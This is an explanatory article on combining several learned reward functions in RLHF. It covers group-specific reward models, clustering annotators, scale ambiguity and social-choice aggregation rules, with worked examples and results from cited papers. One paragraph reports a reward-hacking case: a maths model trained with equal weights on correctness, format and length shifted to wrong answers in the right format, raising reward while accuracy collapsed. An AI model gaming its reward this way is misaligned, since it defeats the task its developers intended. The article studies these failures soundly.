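# Combining Several Learned Reward Functions in RLHF, and How Arbitrary Weights Misrepresent Groups That Disagree

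## What it means to learn several reward functions and combine them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for goals that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to give outputs scores that predict their choices, and further training moves the first model towards outputs with high scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022.

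RLHF usually relies on a single reward function, or reward model, to score responses. This causes problems when the people comparing responses want different things. One remedy is to learn a reward function for each preference group, meaning a set of people whose preferences are similar to each other's and different from those of others, and then combine the functions. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a careless choice can produce a model that serves some groups well and others hardly at all.

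### The three steps of RLHF

The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, spending three to five seconds on an average pair. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues, divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

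Collecting feedback for a chatbot starts with a language model that already follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability, and the starting model is the reference policy. It generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Numerical ratings would take people more effort, and different raters use a scale differently. Comparisons avoid these problems but don't show precisely how strongly anyone feels. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who always values action A at 1, values action B at 10 on 40 per cent of examples, and overlooks B's merits on the other 60 per cent, scoring it 0. Even counting those zeros, B is worth 4 on average, yet the evaluator prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons.

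The next step turns the comparisons into rewards. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, *r* is the reward function and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts *r* so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average over the data:

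$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The person chose *y*<sub>c</sub> and rejected *y*<sub>r</sub>. The loss is 0.13 if the reward function scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between rewards but not their overall level. This hardly matters with one reward function, but it complicates comparing several.

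In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without such a penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text that happens to score well. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power *r*/β. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by half a point, the better-scoring one ends up with 62 per cent of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent at β = 0.1. This is why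 Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that aggregation mistakes that look minor in the reward can grow large in the finished model.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert describes as a mixture of imitation of good examples, preference training (where RLHF dominates), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Questions on which reasonable people differ have no checkable answer, so preference training has to handle most of the disagreement.

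Casper and colleagues report that in three well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time. A developer who fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, called a pooled reward, treats the disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues argue that this fitting is already a form of preference aggregation, because it has to reconcile conflicting judgments in a single score. Even if the developer never sets a weight, pooling in effect weights the groups, largely by how many comparisons each one supplied.

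### Copies, qualities and groups

Researchers speak of "multiple reward functions" in three quite different situations, and the arithmetic is the same in all of them. With reward functions *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the merged reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose there are two reward functions and two candidate responses. Response A scores 3 on the first function and 0 on the second, while response B scores 1 on both. With weights of one half each, A's combined score is 1.5 and B's is 1. A stays ahead as long as the first function's weight is above one third. Whether A should win depends on what the two functions are for.

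The learned reward functions may all be estimates of a single target. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the same comparisons, then normalised each one and averaged them. If A's scores of 3 and 0 come from estimates like these, at least one is badly wrong, and averaging helps cancel the errors. The developer can also test fairly which estimate deserves more weight by holding back some comparisons and seeing which estimate predicts them better. But an ensemble doesn't help when people disagree, because each resample of a pooled dataset contains roughly the same mix of people, so the estimates all tend to favour the same majority.

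In other work, the reward functions score different qualities of a response. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It also describes a wider family of methods that combine such rewards with linear weights. Response A might now be very helpful but quite unsafe, and the weights set how much of one quality the developer will give up for the other. The developer cannot determine the right trade-off from held-out comparisons of helpfulness alone or safety alone.

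Badly chosen weights can be easy to spot when one reward clearly matters most, as correctness does in mathematics. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned two points out of three, and the model soon gave mostly such answers.

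Groups with different preferences have no common standard for scoring responses. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a central server sends the model's responses to every group in each round of training. Each group scores them with its own preference predictor and returns the rewards. The paper's central question is how the server should merge these rewards. If the first group values response A highly and the second does not want it, their reward functions can both be correct. More comparisons would make each function more accurate but would not bring the two closer together, so the weights used to combine them determine how much each group's preferences count.

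Because the arithmetic is the same, it is easy to apply an argument about one situation to another. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) is about inferring one underlying reward function from several that may be wrong, and it likens this to combining the utilities of different agents. It cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, according to which maximising a fixed linear combination of correctly specified utilities gives Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But many different sets of weights give Pareto-optimal outcomes, including some that give one group nearly everything.

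Qualities and groups can also overlap. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish multiple objectives from multiple stakeholders and also consider groups that each put their own weights on the objectives. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use film reviews to construct a majority that cares about positive sentiment and a minority that cares about brevity. In that dataset, the weights on the reward functions for positivity and brevity determine which group's preference prevails, though a developer who saw only the two functions might think the weights were a matter of style.

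### Two senses of "arbitrary"

The word "arbitrary" entered this discussion as a fairly neutral description. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe that RLHF does not specify whose preferences a model should follow, and that developers can try to learn either each labeller's preferences separately or the group's mean preference. As an example of separate learning, they cite *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), which they describe as a proposal to learn multiple reward functions that can be "aggregated in arbitrary manners". Chakraborty and colleagues repeat the phrase, with the same citation, when they review earlier attempts to deal with diverse preferences.

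Kaufmann and colleagues seem to use the phrase to mean that once a developer can predict what each person wants, the predictions can be combined by any rule. This fairly describes the work they cite, in which Bakker and colleagues combined individual scores using a rule from a stated family of welfare functions. The same words are easier to read as a complaint in the introduction to *MaxMin-RLHF*, a paper that argues for one particular rule.

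The complaint would be that developers choose a rule, or a set of weights, without a reason. Others have made this complaint more directly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that "ad-hoc approaches" may yield systems that represent their stakeholders poorly and marginalise significant groups. Shapira and colleagues propose a portfolio of policies so that decision-makers need not commit in advance to a "single, arbitrary definition of social welfare". The criticism discussed below is about the lack of a reason, because letting developers choose a rule is not itself a flaw in a method.

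On this reading, whether a weight is arbitrary depends on the developer's reason for choosing it. Suppose two developers each give two groups a weight of one half. One believes the groups have equal standing and can defend that view to their members, so there is a reason for the weight, though perhaps a poor one. The other only kept the default setting, so the weight is arbitrary, even though the two models may be identical. Even when a developer has a reason for equal weights, the model may not reflect it if the rewards being weighted differ greatly in size.

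### The decisions a developer faces

Conitzer and colleagues ask which humans judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how developers combine the judgments, and how the judgments relate to what people actually prefer. For someone planning to learn several reward functions, these questions become a series of decisions, each of which limits the options for the next.

The developer first decides which groups to recognise. Demographic labels are convenient, but people who share a label may want different things. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that dividing people more finely may leave far fewer respondents in each group, and that a simple population-weighted average does not work for groups that overlap.

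Combining reward functions also requires choosing a scale for each one. Christiano and colleagues gave their rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which is reasonable when every reward function estimates the same thing. Applying this to groups assumes that they all care equally strongly overall. Leaving the rewards unscaled also involves an assumption about weight, because a group whose rewards spread twice as widely effectively gets twice the weight. Bakker and colleagues say they assume, for simplicity, that preferences are comparable between people.

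After setting a scale, the developer picks weights or another welfare rule, an explicit formula that combines the groups' rewards into one score. This choice can change which response ranks higher. In the earlier example, the two groups' scores were 3 and 0 for response A, and 1 and 1 for response B. Averaging the scores favours A, but multiplying them favours B, as does comparing only the worst-off group's score for each response.

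The developer must also decide whether to use one policy or several. If the model may answer the same prompt differently for different groups, the first group can get response A while the second gets one it prefers, which removes much of the conflict. This does not work when everyone must share the same output. Bakker and colleagues, for example, wanted a single statement that a whole group could endorse, so giving each member a separate text would have defeated the purpose.

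Last, the developer chooses how to test the result, and an overall average can hide large errors within each group. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second choose an option. A model that predicts 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second matches the overall 50-50 split exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

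## Learning a separate reward function for each group

Developers split preference data by group because a reward function trained on pooled data gives a response the same score no matter who is asking. If most people want short answers and a minority wants long ones, a single reward function cannot represent both rankings. Separate reward functions preserve both until the developer decides how to combine the functions. However, each function has fewer comparisons to learn from, and developers often don't know who belongs to which group.

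### How far a pooled reward lies from a group's own

Chakraborty and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the whole population gives each choice a probability equal to the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose one group supplies 80 per cent of the comparisons and prefers response A to response B 90 per cent of the time, while the other group prefers A only 10 per cent of the time. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a reward about 1.05 points higher for A than for B. The majority's own reward function would put A ahead by 2.20 points, so pooling understates the majority's preference. The minority's would put A behind by 2.20 points, so pooling reverses the minority's preference.

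The same paper gives a minimum for the mismatch between the pooled reward function and that of a group *u*:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}$$

Here φ* are the parameters of the pooled function, and φ*<sub>u</sub> are the parameters of the group's own function. The group's share of the feedback is η(*u*), and *D* caps the size of the numerical features that describe each response. The quantity ε measures how distinct the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any outcome. In the example, ε is 0.8, so the guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the minority (0.8 × 0.8) as for the majority (0.8 × 0.2). With more than two groups, the theorem covers only a group that is further from some comparison group than all the others are.

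Another theorem in the paper extends this to the trained policy. The group's minimum loss again increases with its distinctness and decreases as its share grows, and it is larger when the KL penalty β is small.

Both results assume that a single Bradley-Terry model describes the mixed population, and mixtures generally violate this assumption. Suppose 80 per cent of people score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, while the other 20 per cent score them at 0, 2 and 4. Across the population, A beats B 73 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that matches those two figures predicts that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 79. Halpern and colleagues point out that averaged preferences can even form a cycle, which no single score can represent, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A although every individual is consistent.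 Pooled training then produces a compromise, which in an idealised setting ranks responses as a Borda count does, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. The bound identifies what puts a group at risk, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for the mismatch in real data.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect, using the language model Tulu2-7B and annotators simulated by GPT-4. They trained a single reward model on two groups with conflicting preferences and varied the ratio of majority to minority users. For each group, they measured accuracy as the share of test comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

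| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by a ratio of 2:1, where the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. The paper reports the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies, which falls as the groups become more unequal in size. The last column instead weights the accuracies by group size, and its figure at 10:1 is about the same as at 1:1. A developer who tested the reward model on the same mix of people that trained it could therefore miss the problem.

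These figures date from 2024 and come from a small model and artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current system. But even a much stronger reward model cannot satisfy both groups if its input contains nothing about who is judging.

### Sorting people into groups

Splitting the data is easiest when the developer already knows each annotator's group and can fit one reward function to each group's comparisons. When group labels are missing, or don't match what people want, the developer has to infer the groups from the annotators' choices.

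Chakraborty and colleagues learn a reward function for each group using expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some of the relevant facts are hidden, in this case which group each person belongs to. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of rough reward functions. It assigns each person to the function that makes all of that person's choices most probable, then refits each function to the choices of the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

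Suppose four people each make four comparisons between a short answer and a long one. Function 1 initially gives the short answer a 70 per cent chance of being chosen, and function 2 gives it 40 per cent. Ana chose the short answer three times, so her fit with function 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.103.

| Person | Short answers chosen | Fit with function 1 | Fit with function 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
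| Ana | 3 of 4 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2 |
| Cy | 4 of 4 | 0.240 | 0.026 | 1 |
| Dee | 2 of 4 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 2 |

Ana and Cy chose the short answer in seven of their eight comparisons, so the refitted function 1 gives it an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Ben and Dee chose it in three of eight, so function 2 now gives it 38 per cent. In the next round nobody changes group, so the algorithm stops.

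Dee has no evident preference but ends up in the group that leans towards long answers. If the two functions had started at 60 and 30 per cent, Dee would have joined Ana and Cy. The final groups can therefore depend on the starting point, especially for people whose preferences are weak or mixed. This version of EM puts each person entirely in one group, whereas versions that allow partial membership would divide Dee between the two.

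In the paper's own test, the training data came from 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups. By the fourth round, EM had assigned every user to the correct group in all three datasets. The test was favourable to EM because the researchers told the algorithm to look for two groups, which was the true number.

Recovery was less complete in a simulation that Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They created three groups of 20 raters, which favoured concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time. Instead of using EM, they clustered raters by the average content and length of the responses each preferred. The match between the clusters and the true groups scored 0.443 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the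 score expected by chance. Although the clusters only partly matched the true groups, training a reward model for each cluster raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent.

The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse this choice mathematically in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. One term in their upper bound on the total error grows with the number of groups, because more reward functions have to be estimated from the same data. Another term reflects how much people differ from the rest of their group, and it falls as groups become smaller and more uniform. Putting everybody in one group produces the pooled reward again, while giving each person their own group leaves each reward function with only one person's comparisons. The best number lies somewhere between and depends on how many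 comparisons each person has contributed.

Some methods skip the reward functions and use EM to sort people into types while training a policy for each type directly on that type's comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes these methods as extensions of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. The developer ends up with several policies and no explicit rewards to weight.

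### Reward functions built from shared parts

If a reward model can take account of who is judging, there is no need to divide people into strict groups. One approach gives a single model an extra input, a short list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes, inferred from a few of their comparisons. The model can then score the same response differently for different people, while still learning from everyone's data.

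*LoRe* (2025) uses a simpler structure. It learns a small set of basis reward functions for the whole population and describes each person by a set of weights on them, with no predefined groups. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, writes the training objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$\min_{V,\,w}\; \sum_{(i,j,n)} -\log \sigma\big(w_n \cdot V(i) - w_n \cdot V(j)\big)$$

Each term covers one comparison in which person *n* preferred response *i* to response *j*. *V*(*i*) is the list of scores that the basis functions give to response *i*, and *w*<sub>n</sub> is the list of the person's weights. Training learns the basis functions and everyone's weights together. Suppose response A scores 3 and 0 on two basis functions and response B scores 1 on both. A person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 values A at 1.8 and B at 1, and so has a 69 per cent chance of choosing A. A person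 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 values A at 0.6 and B at 1, and so has a 40 per cent chance of choosing A.

*LoRe* also uses a weighted sum, but it estimates the weights instead of having someone set them by hand. Each person's weights estimate how that person trades off the basis functions, and the developer can check them against choices by that person that were kept out of training. The developer has no such check for weights that determine how much one group counts relative to another. *LoRe* can therefore replace guesswork about what each person wants, but it doesn't determine how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

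Once the basis functions have been learned, adding a person requires estimating only a few weights. According to Freedman, a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues showed that ten comparisons can be enough. The original method requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Freedman allows negative weights so that one person can dislike a quality that another likes. The basis functions are unlabelled and may not correspond to recognisable qualities such as brevity or warmth.

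*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the reward model. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large model by learning a compact adjustment to its parameters. Here, each user's adjustment is the product of one matrix that all users share and a smaller matrix specific to that user.

Park and colleagues show why sharing part of the reward model across people reduces the data needed. Suppose there are 500 people and the reward model describes each response with 1,000 features. Fitting each person separately takes 500,000 parameters. If ten combinations of those features capture everything that people care about, the shared part needs 10,000 parameters and the personal parts need 5,000 in total. In their error bound, the error in the shared part shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, but the error in each person's part shrinks only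 as that person supplies more comparisons. The bound also requires the preferences of people in the data to vary across all ten combinations. If hardly anyone in the data cares about some quality, the shared part may leave it out, and then a newcomer who cares about it cannot recover it by adjusting their personal weights.

### What comparisons can reveal about groups

All these methods need several comparisons from the same person. Imagine one population in which everyone is indifferent between A and B, and another in which half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. If each person makes only one comparison, A wins about half the time in both populations, and more data of this kind won't distinguish them. EM could even split the indifferent people into those who happened to pick A and those who happened to pick B, and wrongly identify them as two opposed groups.

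Asking each person a second time can distinguish indifferent people from divided ones. If the indifferent people compare A and B again, about half of them repeat their first answer. If the divided people each choose the response they prefer 95 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of them repeat theirs. In practice, the second question would more likely use a different pair that differs in the same quality, since people may remember their first answer.

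A survey by Halpern and colleagues reports formal results from two research teams. Both teams assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. One assumes Bradley-Terry choices, and the other assumes that people always choose the response they value more. In both settings, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish broad approval from polarised support. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preference types under what the survey calls mild structural conditions. A third team obtained nearly complete recovery, again under certain conditions, by asking people to pick the best of three responses. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. These results show what is possible in principle with enough people, so a dataset of ordinary size may not reveal its groups.

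Forced choices add another ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that don't fit a binary choice, or both. An annotator who considers two responses equally good, or thinks the choice depends on what the user meant, still has to pick one. Some of the resulting disagreement would disappear if annotators could mark a tie. A developer who treats all of it as evidence of distinct groups will overestimate how divided the annotators are.

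The methods above therefore can't be used if the developer discards the identifiers that link each person's comparisons. The developer can still match the overall pattern of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe an approach that skips clustering and fits a small ensemble of reward functions, so that if 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, functions with 70 per cent of the ensemble's weight score A higher. The ensemble preserves the amount of disagreement on each pair, but its members don't necessarily correspond to real groups, because different groups of people can produce the same percentages.

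### When the worst-off group is also small

Splitting the data leaves the smallest group with the least reliable reward function. This is a particular problem for the max-min rule, which trains the policy for whichever group is doing worst. If that group is small, training maximizes the reward function most likely to be wrong.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) rerun the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results worsened as its share of the data fell, and came close to the majority's only when that share reached about 20 per cent. To address this, they train a shared layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and give each group its own weights on the layer's outputs. This is the structure of *LoRe* with groups in place of individuals, and it assumes that the developer knows who belongs to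 which group.

The researchers tested the remedy on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. In the first two, they simulated groups whose preferences partly overlap. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority's score was 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent went to brevity for the majority and to a Socratic style, which proceeds by guiding questions, for the minority. The extended version of the paper, by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), gives these average minority scores, where higher is better:

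| Minority share | Reviews, separate functions | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate functions | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above even the shared layer's results. Sharing helped at every minority size on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only up to 10 per cent. At 15 and 20 per cent, separate functions gave the mathematics minority better results. The paper states that the shared method "dominates" on win rate in mathematics, but its figures show the same reversal on that measure. With separate functions, the mathematics score was also lower at 5 per cent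 than at 1 per cent, which is hard to explain by group size and suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

The theory behind the method looks too optimistic for very small groups. With separate functions, the upper limit on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. With a shared layer, the paper derives a limit for every group that shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, this limit would apply even to a group that had supplied no comparisons. Other people's choices can teach the model which qualities matter to people in general, but not how much weight this group gives them. The analysis by Park and colleagues includes a separate error term for those weights, which only the person's own comparisons reduce. Sharing lowers how much data a small group needs, but the developer still has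 to collect some from its members.

### Whether real annotators form distinct clusters

The experiments by Chakraborty, Mukherjee, Gopinadh and their colleagues all used simulated people. The researchers built the groups into the data, so the results show how well a method finds or serves existing groups, but not whether human annotators divide this way. Real annotators do disagree, as the agreement rates reported by Casper and colleagues indicate, but distinct groups, a smooth range of tastes, ambiguous prompts and carelessness could each produce such rates.

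Freedman cites several recent methods, including *LoRe*, as observing that a few dimensions can capture the variety of preferences in a population. This supports using shared parts, but it doesn't establish that people form clusters. If people differ mainly in how much detail they want, one dimension is enough to describe their tastes, whether they gather at two extremes or spread evenly between them. In either case, clustering algorithms return the number of groups requested. Gopinadh and colleagues chose three clusters because that number gave the best silhouette score, which compares how close each person is to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. The score was only 0.199 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the simulation contained three groups.

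A developer with human data can test for clusters more directly by splitting each person's comparisons in half and clustering people separately on each half. If the groups are real, both clusterings should put mostly the same people together. A model with a few groups should also predict held-out choices about as well as a model with separate weights for each person. If the model with separate weights predicts clearly better, people within the groups differ in ways that the group reward functions miss.

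The number of clusters affects how much influence each preference gets. Suppose 60 of 100 people want short answers and 40 want long ones, and the developer gives every cluster equal weight. With two clusters, each preference gets half the total weight. If the algorithm is set to find three clusters and splits the 60 by the tone they like, the preference for short answers gets two-thirds, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the clusters are still weighted equally. Where tastes vary smoothly, nothing about the annotators determines the right number of clusters, so giving each cluster equal weight is no better justified than the choice of that number.

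## Putting separately learned rewards on a common scale

Reward functions learned separately for each group may use different units and zero points. If one group's function gives a response 4 points and another's gives it 1, the first group may like the response more, or training may have produced larger numbers for that group. Equal weights don't resolve this, because they multiply rewards that may already be on different scales.

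### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the constant, *C*(*x*), can even differ from one prompt *x* to the next, because it cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt:

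$$\big[r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

If a group's reward function gives 4 points to an answer about cooking and 1 point to an answer about politics, this doesn't show that the group was happier with the cooking answer. For the same reason, a score of 4 from one group and 1 from another doesn't show which group is better off.

Reward differences have a unit, since a gap of one point always corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better-scoring response. But this unit measures how consistently people choose, which depends only partly on how much they care. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which the chance of choosing one response over another is σ(μ/*s*), where μ is the average gap in quality between them and *s* is the noise in the judgments. Only the ratio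 μ/*s* affects the choices, so a gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 4 with noise of 4 both produce a 73 per cent chance, and training turns both into a learned gap of one point.

A group's learned rewards can therefore be small because its members care little or because they choose carelessly. They can also be small because the group is divided, with 73 per cent of members firmly wanting one response and 27 per cent firmly wanting the other.

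Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that people may overlook a difference that matters a great deal to them. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over another is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward that people would perceive after careful thought; η is a habit, such as favouring a familiar format; and β is attention, not the KL penalty. If attention is the same for every pair and habits have no effect, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by β, so a group that reads half as attentively gets rewards half as large.

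Uneven attention can do more damage by reversing the ranking of two responses. Xing describes three responses, A, B and C, that are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Most people choose the better response in every pair, but they notice B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. The fitted reward function then ranks B above A. Xing also proves that a developer cannot separate reward, attention and habit using comparisons alone, however many they collect.

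The size of the rewards also depends on training. If everyone in a group always prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. The final gap then depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large rewards.

### How the scale changes the winner

Suppose two groups rate three responses, a, b and c, to the same prompt. Group 1 scores them 4, 0 and 3, and group 2 scores them 0, 1 and 0.6. The table shows the equal-weight sum of the two groups' scores when the developer multiplies group 2's scores by 1, 4 or 10.

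| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum, group 2 × 1 | Sum, group 2 × 4 | Sum, group 2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| c | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Winner | | | a | c | b |

Each response wins under one of the multipliers, although group 1 always ranks them a, c, b and group 2 always ranks them b, c, a. The multipliers correspond to different beliefs about group 2. A developer who thinks its members care only mildly would leave their rewards unchanged and choose a. One who thinks they care more but make judgments four times as noisy as group 1's would multiply their rewards by 4 and choose c.

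*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes the same objection to adding reward functions in general. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change that person's best policy, but it can change the best policy for the summed rewards.

Changing the starting point of one group's rewards doesn't change which response has the highest sum. If the developer adds 5 to group 2's original rewards, they become 5, 6 and 5.6, which fit the comparison data equally well. Every response's total rises by 5, so a still wins. But the change can affect the max-min rule. With the original rewards, the lower of the two groups' scores is 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.6 for c, so the rule chooses c. After the addition, the lower scores are 4, 0 and 3, so it chooses a. Group 1 now appears worse off under every response, so the rule ignores group 2 entirely.

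### What each rule has to compare

Economists distinguish between comparing people's gains and comparing their levels of well-being. Rules for combining rewards differ in which of these they require.

| Rule | What must be comparable | Change to one group's rewards that can alter the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Gains: one point must mean the same for every group before weighting | Multiplying them |
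| Max-min | Levels: a given score must mean the same for every group | Multiplying them or adding a constant |
| Product of utilities | Nothing between groups, but each group needs a meaningful zero | Adding a constant |
| Voting on rankings | Nothing | None, if the group's ranking stays the same |

Multiplying the groups' utilities avoids the need for a common unit. If group 2's rewards become ten times as large, so does every product, and the order stays the same. In the example, the products are 0, 0 and 1.8, so c wins. But adding 5 to group 2's rewards changes the products to 20, 0 and 16.8, and a wins. Each group's zero therefore has to represent something, such as what the group would get if nobody reached an agreement. Park and colleagues mention a version by Zhong and colleagues that sets each group's zero at its lowest reward.

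Voting needs no common scale, which is why Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to policies. But rankings don't show how much people like their second choice. In the example, a Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, produces a three-way tie, even though c is a good compromise under most interpretations of the scores.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings alone cannot support a fully satisfactory method of collective choice. With at least three options, no rule can meet all these conditions:

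- It produces a consistent collective ranking whatever people's individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Numerical rewards contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that they don't avoid this result if the numbers cannot be compared between people. Sen allowed each person's utilities to measure how strongly they preferred one option to another, so that someone could prefer a to b twice as strongly as c to b. But he required that multiplying anyone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leave the collective ranking unchanged.

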